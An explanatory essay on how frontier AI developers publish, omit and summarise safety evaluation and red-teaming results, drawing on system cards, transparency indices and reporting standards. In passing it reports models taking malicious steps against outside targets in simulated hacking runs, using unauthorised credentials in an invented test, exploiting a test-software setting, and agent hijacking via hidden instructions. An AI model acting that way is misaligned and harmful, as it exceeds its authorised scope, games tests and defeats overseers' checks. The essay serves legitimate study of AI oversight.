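# What frontier AI developers' publications reveal about their evaluation and red-teaming

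## How internal tests become public documents

Frontier developers are the handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test each new model for dangerous skills, such as breaking into computer networks, and for bad conduct, such as lying to a user about unfinished work. They publish an account of part of that testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. Still, the developer decides what to include, and outsiders have few other ways to learn what the tests were or how they came out. The reporting gap is the difference between the testing a developer did and the testing its publications describe.

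### Evaluation and red teaming

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, with a defined task and scoring method. ProtocolQA, one of many in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), is a typical example. OpenAI uses it to test whether a model could help a beginner fix laboratory work that keeps failing, since such help might enable a beginner to make a biological weapon. Each of the 108 questions gives a published lab procedure with a serious error in it, describes the bad result that follows, and asks for the fix. OpenAI also gave the test to 19 scientists with doctorates and set its threshold for concern at their 80th-percentile score, 54%. Astra scored 41%. Because the model refuses some questions on sensitive biology, OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as correct, which was 45%. OpenAI reports that Astra crossed the threshold on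 three other tests of practical lab knowledge, so the company treats it as a model that could help novices make known biological weapons.

Red teaming is a deliberate search, by people or software, for ways to make a model or system fail or cause harm. Before the Astra release, four outside firms, which OpenAI does not name, looked for jailbreaks, which are requests worded so that the model gives help it should refuse. The firms used a special connection that showed them which layer of the safeguards had stopped each attempt, which ordinary users cannot see. An attack counted as serious if it unlocked behaviour that OpenAI forbids and left the model competent enough to be useful. None of the firms found an attack that met both criteria. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), and the company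 says it has put mitigations in place.

An evaluation gives every model the same tasks, so scores can be compared from year to year. A red team changes its approach as it learns, and its findings depend heavily on who is on it. For example, three chemistry experts tried to plan attacks with Mythos 5.1 and then rated its help from 0 to 4. Anthropic reports that two rated it level with a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it a 0. The two methods overlap, as those ratings suggest. OpenAI also builds a fixed set of prompts from attacks that its software devised against older models, then scores new models on that set.

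### When the testing happens

Developers test a model through most of its life. During training, they save copies of the unfinished model, called snapshots. Anthropic tests several of these so that it can base its final judgement on the trend as well as on the last version.

The next stage is use inside the company. Before making Astra available to staff at large as a coding agent, OpenAI restricted its use and ran tests of its conduct that could block wider access. OpenAI also replayed the last step of 54,218 past coding tasks from its employees, once with Astra and once with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An automated monitor flagged serious misconduct in 34 of the Astra runs and 73 of the GPT-5.6 Sol runs.

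Outside testers usually start shortly before release. They often get 10 to 14 days' notice, according to an evaluator in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. After release, OpenAI keeps searching for jailbreaks and tracking how the model handles harmful requests. A document published on release day can't cover this later work unless the developer updates it.

### The documents and their purposes

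A research paper presents a method or finding to other researchers, and it does not have to be about a model on sale. The developer's own scientists write it, sometimes with academics. In 2024, OpenAI published MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering. Two years later, the Astra card included a score from a revised version of the test.

A system card is a document that a developer publishes about a model's testing and safeguards, normally at release. Some companies call it a "model card" or "model report". The format descends from the model card that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. The newsletter article *The Claude 4 System Card is a Wild Read* describes that model card as a sort of "nutrition facts" label for machine-learning models.

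A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a test finds one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework, which California law now requires large developers to do. Nine of the twelve frameworks covered when or how often to test, typically during training, before release and after it. Outsiders need the framework to notice when a system card leaves out a test the developer promised to run.

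In a risk report, a developer uses test results and other evidence to argue how large a given risk is. Anthropic keeps its risk reports separate from its system cards. A system card covers one release, while a risk report covers all the company's models on a given date and the protections around them. Readers need both documents. In the September 2026 system card, for example, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophe from a misbehaving model as low, having earlier rated it very low, and refers readers to the previous month's risk report for the reasons.

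Third-party reports come from outside organisations that have tested a model. Many readers see only a summary of a few paragraphs in the developer's card, but some evaluators also publish the full report on their own websites, and the fuller version can change how much weight a result deserves. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with Astra but that it got four, so it cut down its assessment. According to NPR, several evaluators have adopted a standard stating that 20 business days or more are often necessary. OpenAI's summary of SecureBio's findings gives scores but not the testing time, although its summary of work by another evaluator, Apollo Research, mentions a three-day limit.

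In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and both published what they found.

### From a result to a sentence

An invented test shows how a result travels into print. A developer's safety team writes 200 coding tasks. In each one the model will come across a password that belongs to somebody else. It can finish the job without the password, only more slowly, and the score is the share of tasks in which it uses the password anyway. The team gets these results:

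| Version and setting | Tasks in which the model used the password |
|---|---|
| Snapshot from halfway through training | 62 of 200 (31%) |
| Previous model, standard settings | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| Release version, standard settings | 18 of 200 (9%) |
| Release version, ten times the working time | 44 of 200 (22%) |
| Release version, with a reminder of its permissions | 4 of 200 (2%) |

Someone reading the logs also notices that in 50 of the 200 standard runs on the release version, the model's output included a remark that the password looked like bait. The system card comes out some weeks later with one sentence on the subject: "The model rarely used credentials without authorisation, and did so less often than its predecessor."

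Developers choose which tests to publish, and they may leave one out entirely, perhaps because every recent model passes it, the software was faulty, or the result is awkward. OpenAI names several tests that it has retired from its system cards as too easy, including two hacking tests. When it retired two biology tests, it also published final scores for both and disclosed a flaw in one. That test asked the model to pick out proteins that bind to a target, without telling it how many of the candidates did. Some snapshots of the model worked out that there was only one, because a setting in the test software had "single_true" in its name. If OpenAI had dropped the test without explanation, outsiders would have had no reason to doubt the scores in its older cards.

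The developer then chooses which results to publish. The card includes the comparison with the previous model under standard settings and omits the 22%. The omission may not be deliberate concealment, since the comparison is fair only under equal settings. But a customer who plans to leave the model working overnight would want the 22% more than any other number in the table. In a milder, real case, OpenAI measured how well Astra can control its own written reasoning, using a suite of more than 13,000 tasks from five sources. It published results for three of the sources and said they correlated closely with the full suite, but did not publish the numbers behind that claim.

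The summary replaces 9% with "rarely", and summaries can also leave out a finding entirely. The Astra card opens with a seven-point overview, which OpenAI also published as a separate page. It describes Astra as stronger than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope. The overview omits a finding, reported much further down the card, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested the model. In simulated hacking exercises whose rules did not mention internet access, Astra took malicious steps against outside targets, such as offering harmful code to an open-source project, in 60 of 499 runs. When the rules more explicitly ruled out internet access, it still did so in 2 of 500. The overview may well be right, because the institute's result includes no figure for the predecessor and Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake.

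Developers redact details that could do harm if made public. In the invented case, the authors delete the description of where the password was, because the test would be spoiled for a model that had seen it in training. Without that description, readers can't judge how obvious the bait was. OpenAI calls its chapter on Astra's safeguards a public summary of an internal report, with details that might help attackers left out. For its work on biological risk, it wrote three attack scenarios, each with a different pathogen and culprit, and showed them only to selected outsiders. The public file of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has the word "Redacted" in its name.

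Finally, an editor shortens the paragraph and cuts the remark about bait as a digression. Edits sometimes continue after publication. According to OpenAI's change log for the Astra card, the company corrected its scores on a health test after finding a faulty configuration, and removed a chart to reduce confusion.

The invented sentence is defensible if 9% counts as rare, but readers could not infer from it the 22% figure or the 50 runs in which the model suspected a trap.

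### Run or not run, reported or not reported

Whether anyone ran a test and whether the developer reported on it are separate questions, and together they give four possibilities.

| | Reported | Not reported |
|---|---|---|
| **Run** | The developer publishes a result or describes the test | A result exists, but the publications do not mention it |
| **Not run** | The developer states that nobody ran the test | Nobody ran the test, and the publications do not mention it |

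Most of a system card describes tests that were run. Statements that a test was not run are rarer but useful. OpenAI reports that the UK institute said it could not complete its tests of how easily a monitor can follow Astra through long tasks. Anthropic warns that, for models that do not advance the frontier, it may skip costly work such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. This warning is general, so readers still have to find out which models it applies to.

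Suppose the card for the invented developer's next model doesn't mention passwords. The omission fits both cells in the right-hand column, because the team may have run the test and left the result out, or it may have dropped the test. A critic who concludes either that the company is hiding something or that it never checked has gone beyond the evidence. The developer could settle the matter with a single line. OpenAI partly does this in its notes on retired tests, where it explains why the scores are gone but doesn't always say whether anyone still ran the test.

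"Run" can be ambiguous, because every test is run on a particular version of a model. METR was among the outside bodies that tested the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). METR tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one that went on sale, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Using a stronger version errs on the side of caution when testing for dangerous skills, but a test of an early version's conduct would establish much less about the released model, since later training can change how a model behaves.

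A test that a developer ran and reported may still be of little use to readers. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives the example of a private 33-question test on biological weapons in Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic gave the topic but no sample question, so readers cannot tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a course of work, or whether a short general answer would have earned the marks. These possibilities imply very different levels of danger. Reed and colleagues think one example would help a good deal, with the sensitive parts redacted if necessary.

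## How often developers publish safety results

In 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, checked 857 Chinese AI models for published safety results of any kind. Nine companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent, released the models between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express reports that 31 of them, or 3.6%, had a result that readers could match to a specific model. Only nine had such a result available by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813. The other 13 presumably had a statement about safety but no result.

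Other studies arrive at far higher figures, largely because they count differently.

### What counts as a result, and what counts as a model

SemiAnalysis counted a result only if it concerned a named model and a topic such as toxic output, resistance to jailbreaks, privacy or dangerous capabilities. The result could be a number or a substantive finding in words, but not a general claim that the company had evaluated the model or trained it to be safe. Excluding such claims seems right, since they are easy to make and give readers no useful information.

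How SemiAnalysis counted models matters just as much. According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the 857 models consist of 741 product models and 116 research models, and a result for a main model did not count for its other sizes and versions. A company that released a model in ten sizes, with a thorough safety report on only the largest, would therefore have a rate of 10%, while a company that released a single model with an equally thorough report would have a rate of 100%. SemiAnalysis warns against ranking companies by their rates, because each divides and names its versions differently. The overall rate of 3.6% has the same weakness, and the share of flagship models with a published result may well be higher. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers.

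The rule also misses some tests whose results are public. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, released safety evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) in July 2025, and rated nine of them medium risk. But most of the institute's reported results are anonymous, according to the ChinAI newsletter article *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A count of named models has to leave out anonymous results because nobody can match them to a release.

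A looser counting rule gives a very different result. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and labelled each topic "detailed", "mentioned only" or "absent". About 65% of the cards mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially, while more than 90% covered the model's architecture and performance scores. The samples are too different to compare this result directly with the Chinese figure, but the counting rules also differ. If a card states only that the developer evaluated the model for safety, *AI Transparency Atlas* would count it as a mention, while SemiAnalysis would not count it at all.

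The Atlas also shows how a careful search can miss a result. In the documents they studied, Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names, and information about a model's use appeared under 97 of them. A coder who looks only for a heading called "Safety" will record some published results as missing.

### How much detail developers give

A yes-or-no count treats a single score in a launch announcement the same as a long chapter with methods and caveats. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues graded the level of detail from 0 to 3 in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025). A report gets 0 on a topic if it contains nothing or only a generic reference, 1 if it vaguely states that the developer checks for the problem, and 2 if it gives a concrete result but says little about the method. It gets 3 if readers could understand how the test worked and what its limits were. The researchers did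 not judge the tests themselves, so a detailed account of a badly designed test can still get a 3.

They applied this scale to 186 reports that developers published with their models and to 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them from outsiders. They counted a model family released in several sizes at once as one release, which avoids the problem in the Chinese count. To check consistency, two people independently scored 20 of the release reports. Their agreement was 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

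The study covers seven kinds of social impact. It leaves out dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons, so it can't show how often developers report the tests that dominate their safety frameworks. The yearly means in this table combine the study's quarterly figures.

| Topic | Release reports scoring 0 | Mean score, 2022 (17 releases) | Mean score, January to September 2025 (47 releases) |
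|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1.12 | 0.81 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 1.71 | 0.23 |
| Privacy | 83% | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 92% | 0.35 | 0.06 |

The mean across all seven topics halved, from 0.84 to 0.42. About half of that fall came from environmental costs, a topic on which developers had once been fairly forthcoming. Part of the decline may reflect new developers that never reported much, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within companies. Meta, for example, described its bias tests well for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release. In interviews with the researchers, several developers linked such changes to commercial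 and political pressures.

The decline was also uneven. Bias averaged 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, its highest since early 2023, but that quarter had only 11 releases.

Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party studies averaged 2.64, but the two averages aren't directly comparable. A third-party study gets scores only for the topics it evaluated, while a developer's release report gets a zero for every topic it omits. Of the 1,302 scores for release reports, 873 were zeros. Release reports average 0.56 with the zeros and about 1.7 without them. (The published 0.77 appears to include material that developers issued later.) More than half of the gap between developers and third parties therefore comes from omitted topics, and the rest comes from thin reporting on the topics developers do cover.

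The choice of topics also affects how companies compare. DeepSeek averaged 0.77, ahead of OpenAI at 0.74 and Anthropic at 0.51, mainly because it disclosed more about its costs. On sensitive content, which is closer to what most people mean by safety, DeepSeek was slightly behind both.

### An index that fell by 17 points

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators that range from training data to usage policies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. Some companies became more secretive. In 2024, for example, OpenAI disclosed whose computers it trained on, but in 2025 it did not.

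But about two-thirds of the drop comes from a change in which companies the index covers. Four of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) were not in the previous one, and their scores averaged 21.5. Of the nine companies in both editions, seven had lower scores, while IBM rose by 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose by 16. Wan and colleagues give exact changes for eight of the nine, and the average is a fall of just under six points.

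Even that smaller fall is hard to interpret, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones, deliberately making some harder to satisfy. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point for a very broad description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. A company that disclosed the same things in both years could have lost points.

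The researchers also collected evidence differently in 2025. In 2024, 14 companies wrote their own reports for the index, which included much that they had never published. In 2025, only seven did, and the researchers compiled the other six reports from public sources. The companies' own reports scored roughly twice as high as the compiled ones, partly because they could include unpublished information. Companies that agree to write a report may also be more open already. Mistral's score, which fell from 55 to 18, shows how these changes can combine. Mistral did not write its own report in 2025, and its flagship model was no longer publicly downloadable.

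Two indicators are more informative about safety testing than the total. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their flagship model's capabilities when they released it, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) had published tests of its risks by then. Both figures cover the same companies in the same year and use the same rule on timing, so comparing them avoids the problems with the trend. Companies have much more reason to advertise a model's capabilities than its risks.

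### What a zero means

All of these studies require a judgment about how to interpret a missing result. SemiAnalysis cautions that not finding a result in the documents it examined does not prove that the company ran no test.

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, the first of which was to red-team their models. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point only if the search found a good enough document from the company itself. The mean score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

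Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company might keep a promise without publishing any evidence, and that only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. They defend the rule by arguing that the promises were public and high-profile, and that companies can raise their scores by publishing more. That is a good reason to use the scores to judge accountability, but the scores do not measure what companies did. For example, only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for red teaming that covered all the risks listed in the commitments. The other 14 companies may have tested for fewer risks, or they may not have published a full list of the risks they tested for.

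Four of the 30 indicators concern labels or watermarks for AI-generated images and sound, and companies whose models generate neither received those points automatically. Anthropic, whose Claude models produce text, scored 24 out of 30 (80%), ahead of Google's 23 (77%). If those four indicators don't apply to Anthropic, excluding them gives it 20 out of 26, which is also 77%.

Companies' rankings can even reverse depending on how a study scores topics they didn't cover. Reuel and colleagues examined one release each from Amazon and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and three from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The table shows the companies' scores under the study's rule, which counts a missing topic as 0, and under an alternative that averages only the topics a company covered.

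| | Amazon | ByteDance | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics with a score above 0 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Mean, counting silence as 0 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Mean, leaving silence out | 1.0 | 2.0 | No score |

Amazon mentioned four topics vaguely. ByteDance gave a concrete result on one, sensitive content, and nothing specific on the other six. Amazon ranks above ByteDance if silence on a topic counts as 0, and below it if those topics are left out of the average. xAI ranks last under the first rule and is unranked under the second. Neither rule is satisfactory, because the first rewards a developer for briefly mentioning every topic, and the second lets a developer raise its average by omitting topics on which it has little to report. It would be more informative to publish both the number of topics each company covered and a score for how well it covered them.

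Under Reuel and colleagues' scoring rules, a developer that said it had not evaluated something would also have scored 0, though the researchers found no such statement. On some indicators of the Transparency Index, by contrast, a company can earn a point by stating that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it.

It is sometimes fairer to count silence against a company when it concerns a safety framework rather than a test result. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies in areas such as risk assessment, current harms and safety frameworks. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reports that no company scored above the C range in the December 2025 index. Anthropic ranked first, slightly ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The three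 Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, got D grades, with Alibaba Cloud lowest at D-minus. None of the three had a public safety framework, and DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud got failing grades in that area. Some of them may have a private policy, but outsiders can't hold a company to a document they have never seen, whereas a private test can still protect the public if the company acts on the result.

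Studies involve so many choices that they can disagree widely about one company. xAI scored 14 out of 100 on the Transparency Index, joint last with Midjourney, and Reuel and colleagues gave it 0.0. But it scored about 80%, among the best results, in a second exercise by Mamirov and colleagues, which used three language models to score public documentation for 50 models. That exercise gives 45% of the marks to safety tests and critical risks, whereas the Transparency Index gives a third of its points to data, computing power and other inputs, on which xAI disclosed almost nothing. The Transparency Index assessed Grok 3, while Mamirov and colleagues also reviewed documentation for the much later Grok 4.1, by which time xAI had changed what it published.

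### The case of Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card or any other account of safety testing. Researchers at rival companies criticised it in public. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and was advising xAI, then wrote on the social network X that the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations on the model. He did not give the results. On 20 August, six weeks after the launch, xAI published a model card with scores on hazardous biological and chemical knowledge, hacking and honesty, among other things.

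Critics were correct that xAI had published nothing during those six weeks, but if Hendrycks, an adviser to the company, was right, it had already run the tests. The August card does not fully confirm his account. Its results could come from tests run after the July launch, so outsiders had only his word that xAI had tested the model before then.

None of the counting studies used Grok 4 as an example, but their rules would have treated it in different ways:

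| Question | 1 August 2025 | 1 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Had xAI run dangerous-capability tests, according to its adviser? | Yes | Yes |
| Is there a published result for the named model? (SemiAnalysis, main count) | No | Yes |
| Was there a result at or before launch? (SemiAnalysis, launch count) | No | No |
| Did the company publish risk tests with the release? (Transparency Index) | No | No |
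| Has the company published evidence of safety evaluations? (White House study) | No | Yes |

The first row does not change, and none of the studies measures it. Hendrycks's post would have made no difference to SemiAnalysis, which disregards general claims that a company has tested a model. The answers to the other questions depend on whether late publication counts. Recording both dates, as SemiAnalysis did, is useful because a late card still lets researchers examine the results and compare them with the next model's. But it comes too late for customers who had to decide in July whether to use Grok 4, and for anyone who might have objected to the release.

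Like Grok 4, at least two other models released that year had no safety report at launch. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April with no system card, explaining that the model was not at the frontier.

### What the main developers publish now

OpenAI and Anthropic published long system cards for major models in 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.1. In late 2025, Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the documentation for several models. Google's documentation for Gemini 3 had sections on safety evaluations and frontier risks, while xAI's for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals, resistance to attack and knowledge that could be misused. xAI had been silent about Grok 4 a few months earlier. Meta was disclosing less when Wan and colleagues assessed it. It had published a technical report for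 Llama 2 but not for Llama 4, although the Llama 4 documentation does discuss safeguards and critical risks.

The Indian Express notes that the leading American companies have published safety documents for some of their major launches, but these examples don't establish a rate. Calculating one would require listing all their releases, including minor versions, and applying one rule to each, as SemiAnalysis did for China. Without that count, the 3.6% figure doesn't show that Chinese companies report less often than American ones, even if the most prominent examples suggest it.

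There is better evidence that developers differ in what their reports cover. SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests across three dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. OpenAI and Anthropic report on all three, though not always under those names.

Outside evaluators fill some of the gaps in what developers publish. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, a calendar event or a document and the model carries them out. CAISI chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each situation and measured how often the model followed the hidden instructions. In the space for the developer's own results on agent security, CAISI noted that Z.ai had not reported any, but not whether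 Z.ai had run such tests.

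## Whether readers can check a reported evaluation

A published score can be accurate and still be almost impossible to interpret. Suppose a developer reports that its new model scored 60% on a virology test. Before drawing any conclusion about danger, a reader needs answers to eight questions:

- Which threat does the test bear on? Textbook knowledge might help a beginner, but it reveals little about whether the model could help an expert design a new virus.
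- What did the questions ask for? Choosing one answer out of four is much easier than explaining how to rescue a failed experiment.
- Which version of the model took the test?
- Were the safeguards on? If they were, a low score may reflect refusals and not ignorance.
- How much effort went into elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, extra training and repeated tries that bring out a model's best performance?
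- How do people do on the same questions? A score of 60% is worrying if virologists average 22%, and much less so if undergraduates average 90%.
- How precise is the score? On a 30-question test, a gap of a few points between two models may be chance.
- What result would have changed the developer's decision? If no score would have led to stronger safeguards or a delay, the test did not affect the decision.

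### The STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, turned questions like these into a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts, some at frontier AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups: relevance to a threat, test construction and grading, elicitation, the model's performance, the baseline for comparison, and the interpretation of results. It applies to benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) and doesn't fully cover red teaming or uplift trials.

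Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a fuller one. A report gets half a point for meeting the minimum, a full point for meeting both and nothing otherwise. If people graded the answers, for example, the report must at least give their qualifications and any institutional affiliation. For full credit, it must also say how many graders there were and how the developer recruited them. For thresholds, the report must at least state whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability. For full credit, it must also give the score ranges, justify them and disclose whether the developer set them before or after running the test. The timing matters because a developer who already knows the score can set the threshold just above it.

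Some criteria are alternatives, because a test graded by software needs different details from one graded by people. The five criteria on interpretation apply to the whole report, and the rest apply to each test.

STREAM counts only what is in the report. If a benchmark's creators published human scores, a developer gets no credit for them unless its report repeats them. This is strict, since a specialist could look up the missing scores in minutes, but most readers of a system card are not specialists. Like the 0-to-3 scale for social impacts, STREAM grades the reporting rather than the test, so a high score is not evidence that a model is safe.

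### Three model reports from spring 2025

Reed and colleagues compared three reports with the STREAM standard: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three came out before STREAM. They were among the most detailed reports of their time, so reports across the industry probably meet the standard less well.

For most of the tests, two analysts worked independently and noted the passage behind each judgement, but only one did the first pass on Gemini. All three researchers then met to settle disagreements, decided the few they could not resolve by majority vote, and invited the companies' safety teams to object. The researchers had helped write STREAM, and they accept that other people might reasonably grade some items differently.

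Of the 23 criteria in the tally, eight were each fully met by at least one report, and another eight were each partly met by at least one. No single test came close to meeting all 16, even partly. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its ProtocolQA test, and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

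None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. No developer printed a sample question, described its elicitation in full or specified what evidence would have led it to a different conclusion about the model's capabilities. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may withhold such details for fear of helping attackers, leaking test questions into future training data or giving away commercially valuable methods. Some developers may not have thought to include them.

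The companies could easily have filled other gaps, because one had published what another left out. All three used a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, but only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, and only the other two gave human scores. Google DeepMind's chart compares Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, and the new model looks somewhat better. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to the chart, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison favors the model, because the experts had answered a harder version of the test.

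The format of that test also affected OpenAI's results. For o3, OpenAI used a version in which the model had to pick a single correct answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. Readers could easily have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, which requires finding every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

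### One virology test in the Astra card

OpenAI had switched to the harder format by September 2026, when it published its system card for GPT-6 Astra. The table compares the card's account of the test with the eight questions above.

| What a reader needs | What OpenAI provides |
|---|---|
| Threat | Help for novices in making known biological weapons. OpenAI thinks practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles. |
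| Test content | 322 questions that PhD-level virologists wrote and reviewed. Each describes a laboratory scenario followed by 4 to 10 statements, and the model must pick exactly the true ones. There is no sample question. |
| Model version | "Astra", with no particular snapshot named |
| Safeguards | The model refused some questions. It scored 55.78%, or 63.11% if refusals count as correct. |
| Elicitation | A general remark, covering all the capability tests, that OpenAI tried various methods |
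| Human baseline | 36 virology experts, with a mean of 22.1% and a 78th-percentile score of 30.8% |
| Uncertainty | No number of runs or margin of error in the text |
| Decision rule | A threshold of 31% for this test, but no rule for combining it with the other three |

This is enough to support the main finding. Astra scored about 25 points above the threshold, and with 322 questions, sampling error is five to six points in either direction. Reporting a margin of error would therefore not have changed the conclusion, though it would matter in a comparison with a model that scored 53%. A single run could not have produced 55.78%, because 179 correct answers out of 322 would be 55.59% and 180 would be 55.90%. OpenAI probably averaged several runs, but it doesn't say so.

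The missing detail on elicitation also matters little here. OpenAI doesn't specify whether Astra could search the web during the virology test. It does list the tools Astra had in a different test, on predicting whether altered virus shells will package properly: example data, a programming environment and web search. Better elicitation could only have raised the virology score, which was already over the threshold. Elicitation matters much more when a developer uses a low score as reassurance. Astra fell short of the threshold on ProtocolQA, for example, so a reader would want to know how hard OpenAI had tried to raise that score.

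The decision rule is the weakest part. Astra crossed the threshold on three biology tests, but OpenAI suspects that all except the virology test are saturated, meaning they can no longer distinguish between strong models. OpenAI does not say what it would have concluded if Astra had scored 25% on the virology test.

The blog post *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next* finds OpenAI's biological classification clear but criticises the system card's chapter on AI self-improvement for not explaining what the results mean or where the threshold lies. In one of that chapter's tests, Astra had to find bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments and scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41 bugs. OpenAI says this is below its threshold but doesn't give the threshold, so readers can't tell whether the next model would cross it by finding one more bug or six more.

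### Results before and after safeguards

How refusals are scored can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. Another of the four biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down. Astra got 38 right, or 63%, well short of the 80% threshold. It refused or only partly answered 16 others, and counting those as correct raised its score to 90%. To reach the threshold, it would have needed to know 10 of those 16 answers. OpenAI calls the adjusted score a conservative upper bound, and it seems sensible to err toward overestimating danger. But if those 16 answers aren't counted as correct, Astra exceeds the thresholds on two tests instead of three.

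SecureBio leaves refused questions out of the calculation. It scored a pre-release version of Astra at 57.8% on the virology test. OpenAI's figures would give about 60% by the same method. OpenAI's testing alone therefore yields three defensible scores for one model, about 56%, 60% and 63%, and readers who compare system cards need to know how each developer counted refusals.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should test each model both without safeguards and with them, and publish both sets of results. The results without safeguards estimate the harm someone could do with unrestricted access, which an attacker could gain by finding a jailbreak, stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or removing the safeguards through further training. The results with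 safeguards estimate what a person can get from the model as the company offers it. Neither set is enough on its own to decide how to release a model.

| | Model reliably refuses dangerous requests | Model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability found without safeguards** | Probably safe to release, even as a download | Possibly safe now, but the safeguards need work before a stronger model arrives |
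| **Dangerous capability found without safeguards** | Possibly safe through the company's own service, but not as a download | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

Bowen and colleagues reviewed what companies had published about models from 2024 and found that few reported results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so for o1, with figures and methods. Google reported dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards in place, and said that refusals had increased but gave no rate. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models but did not define the term or publish results for the safeguarded version. Meta summarized its chemical and biological tests of Llama 3.1 in one sentence, without making clear which version it had tested. In a separate hacking study, Meta described some models as "without guardrails", although they still refused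 some requests. DeepSeek published no safety evaluation for its V3 model, and Alibaba published a brief evaluation of how often Qwen-2 complied with harmful requests.

Developers often train a model to be useful and to refuse at the same time, which leaves no earlier version without safeguards to test. They then have to build a "helpful-only" version, and the extra training can make the model worse at the task. In one of the Astra card's tests, which involves predicting how mutations change a human protein, the ordinary model scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version scored 0.35. OpenAI reports the higher score, which seems right when the aim is to find the limit of what the model can do.

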